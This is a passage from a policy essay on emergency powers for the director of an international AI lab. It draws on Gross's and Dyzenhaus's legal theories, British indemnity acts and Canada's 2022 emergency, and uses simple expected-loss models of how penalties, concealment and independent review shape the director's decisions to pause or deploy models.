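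In this model, both the measure and the official's protection from punishment lapse without ratification. Gross writes that if the public decides "not to decide", the official may still face civil or criminal penalties. Gross considers this uncertainty useful because it makes breaking the law riskier for officials. Even popular officials can wait a long time for vindication. General Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine for defying a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to repay him.

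A director who gives an emergency order under the treaty is using a lawful power, so Gross's model does not apply to most refusals to ratify. It becomes relevant if the founders allow only halting orders. Suppose attackers are shutting down the electricity grid, eight delegates are unreachable, and the director deploys an unapproved model. Within the hour, the director tells every government that the deployment breaches the treaty and accepts whatever they decide. The ban on such deployments would survive, and the states would have been defended. But releasing the model may require keys that several people hold, and each of them would be taking the same risk as the director.

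Gross discusses several objections to his own view, including that officials who break the law may teach everyone else to ignore it. An official who has already broken one law may also break the duty to admit it. President Jefferson, whose view of emergencies Gross draws on, admitted in a private letter, but not in public, that he had gone beyond the constitution. A lab could reduce the risk of concealment by keeping logs that the director can't alter and sending copies to the member states.

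In *The Constitution of Law*, the legal theorist Dyzenhaus attacks the uncertainty on which the model depends. He argues that officials who know how the system works will come to expect forgiveness and will usually get it. Gross's own account of American lawsuits supports him. People can sue federal officials personally for violating constitutional rights, but Gross acknowledges that the government almost always pays. Dyzenhaus prefers laws passed in advance that let judges check whether officials acted in a "spirit of legality", a phrase he takes from the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey. A lab with defined emergency powers and a tribunal would be closer to that approach.

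### How parliaments forgave ministers

British governments have often asked Parliament to pass an act of indemnity, a law protecting people from the consequences of something they did unlawfully. After a cold, wet summer in 1766, crowds who feared a famine attacked barns, and the government banned grain exports while Parliament was away. On 10 September, two weeks before the ban, ministers had postponed Parliament's return until November. They at first insisted that the ban was lawful and needed no indemnity. Their opponents mostly accepted that it was necessary, but pointed out that Parliament could have met in September. Parliament passed the indemnity anyway. A lab's council should be less forgiving of a director who puts off a meeting that could have decided the matter and then acts alone.

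Later indemnities often covered paperwork errors. Morrison's fire regulations needed one in 1944. In 1951 the government asked for another to cover about 250 orders after misreading the law on publishing them, according to Hansard (1951). Hansard (1974) lists 11 indemnity acts for members of Parliament since 1945, the first two of which validated elections. This record gives some support to Dyzenhaus's prediction that officials will expect forgiveness, though clerical errors are much easier to forgive than torture.

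The wording of an indemnity determines how much it excuses. After the Boer War, the Cape and Natal colonies protected only acts that officers had done in good faith. *Responsible government in the Dominions* records that in 1906 Natal went further and treated everything its officials had done during a rebellion as done in good faith, which drew severe criticism in Britain and South Africa. The 1951 act was more careful. Under a late amendment, Hansard reports, it could protect an order the government had failed to list only if the House of Commons considered the order and voted to include it. A lab's council could likewise excuse named orders one at a time, after somebody other than the director has judged whether each was given in good faith.

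### How penalties change what a director does

The earlier formula can show how a penalty affects the director's decision to issue an order. In the earlier example of a pause, ignoring a real danger causes a loss of L = 100 and a needless pause causes a loss of C = 20. A director who weighs only these public losses orders the pause when p, the chance that it is justified, is above C/(L + C), or about 17 per cent.

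If the director also suffers a personal penalty D, in the same units, whenever the order proves unjustified, the director's expected loss from acting becomes (1 − p)(C + D). The director then acts only when p is above (C + D)/(L + C + D). With D = 80, that is 100/200, or 50 per cent. If the chance of real danger is 30 per cent, the states' expected loss is 14 from a pause and 30 from letting the model run. The director's expected loss is 70 from a pause and 30 from letting the model run, so the director lets it run.

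In practice the penalty would depend on how the council votes. Suppose the council refuses half of all unjustified orders and a tenth of justified ones, and fails to decide on 40 per cent of unjustified orders and 20 per cent of justified ones. If only a refusal brings the penalty, the director acts when p is above 39 per cent. If a failure to decide also brings it, the threshold rises to 55 per cent. If the director is penalised only for unreasonable orders, and one in ten unjustified orders is unreasonable, the threshold falls to 22 per cent.

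States could restore the balance by also penalising a director who fails to act on a real danger. To bring the threshold back down to 17 per cent, that penalty would have to be 400, five times the penalty for a needless pause. States cannot make dismissal five times as severe, so it is easier to reduce the penalty for acting.

Enabling orders are different. The threshold for the earlier deployment, with L = 10 and C = 200, was 95 per cent. But a director who is proud of the new model might count only a tenth of the possible harm and deploy at 67 per cent. A penalty of 80 would raise the director's threshold to 91 per cent. A treaty could reasonably be stricter about wrongly releasing a model than about wrongly stopping one.

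These figures are based on a director who calculates honestly and cares as much about the states' losses as about personal ones. Some directors would pause a dangerous model whatever it did to their career, while others would hesitate even without a formal penalty, because being publicly wrong is unpleasant enough to deter them.

### Hiding and escalating

Once an order is in force, the threat of dismissal can make a director bolder. Suppose a director who has ordered an unpopular pause expects a 70 per cent chance of losing the job. Extending the pause to every model in the lab might turn up evidence that proves the director right, and would cut that chance to 50 per cent. If the penalty for dismissal is D = 80, the expected penalty falls from 56 to 40. The director gains 16 by widening the order, and may do so even if it brings the member states no benefit and leaves them slightly less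 than 16 worse off.

Hiding evidence is even easier. A director who learns on day 2 that a faulty monitor caused the alarm could admit it and risk dismissal, or say nothing and hope that the engineers find a real problem before the vote. The penalty for concealment must therefore be much heavier than the penalty for error. A treaty could also promise that a director who promptly reports their own mistake and withdraws the order will not be dismissed for it.

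### A review before any vote on removal

The judges in Bustani's case wanted an independent body to hear the accused official before a dismissal. A lab would also benefit from one, because delegates who have just lost an argument with the director are poorly placed to judge whether the director behaved reasonably. The founders could choose a pool of reviewers before any emergency, and three could be drawn by lot when a review is needed. They would ask what the director knew when giving the order, whether the director told the states everything relevant, and whether a careful director could have given the same order.

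Canada requires an inquiry after an emergency, whether or not the emergency was popular. The government must set it up within 60 days of revoking the declaration, according to the Attorney General's 2022 filing. A lab should likewise review some of the orders that states confirm, because the director may have won the vote by exaggerating the danger. It should also review serious incidents in which the director gave no order, so that the director doesn't face questions only for acting.

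The Canadian experience also shows how hard it is to judge whether an emergency measure was reasonable. In February 2022 the government declared an emergency over protests and blockades that truckers had begun. The House of Commons confirmed it, and the judge who led the inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test. But in January 2026, as Jones and Khaled explain, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the declaration was unlawful, because there had been no threat to national security as the law defined it and no emergency that other laws couldn't handle. In the *Memorandum of Argument* (2026), the Attorney General of Canada asks the Supreme Court to take the case.

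A judge-led inquiry and an appeal court can disagree about the same declaration after years of study, so a director who had twenty minutes to decide deserves some room for error. Reviewers should not recommend removal just because they would have decided differently. The table shows how this principle applies to the consequences discussed above.

| Finding | Order | Director |
|---|---|---|
| The council failed to decide | The default applies | No consequence |
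| The council refused an order that was reasonable when given | Ends that day | Written explanation |
| The council refused an order that was unreasonable when given | Ends that day | Emergency power passes to the deputy; ten members can vote for removal |
| The director hid or falsified evidence, even if the council confirmed the order | The council votes again | Removal vote; states can waive immunity |

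The review will take time. Outside investigators needed 38 days from the alert to publish their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, and a review that decides a director's career could take longer. Meanwhile, the deputy could hold the emergency power while the director continued with other work. This would stop a director under threat from escalating, but it would also let eight hostile states take that power from a director for a month by refusing one order. To guard against that, the reviewers could decide within three days whether the case was strong enough to justify the transfer, and return the power at once if it was not.
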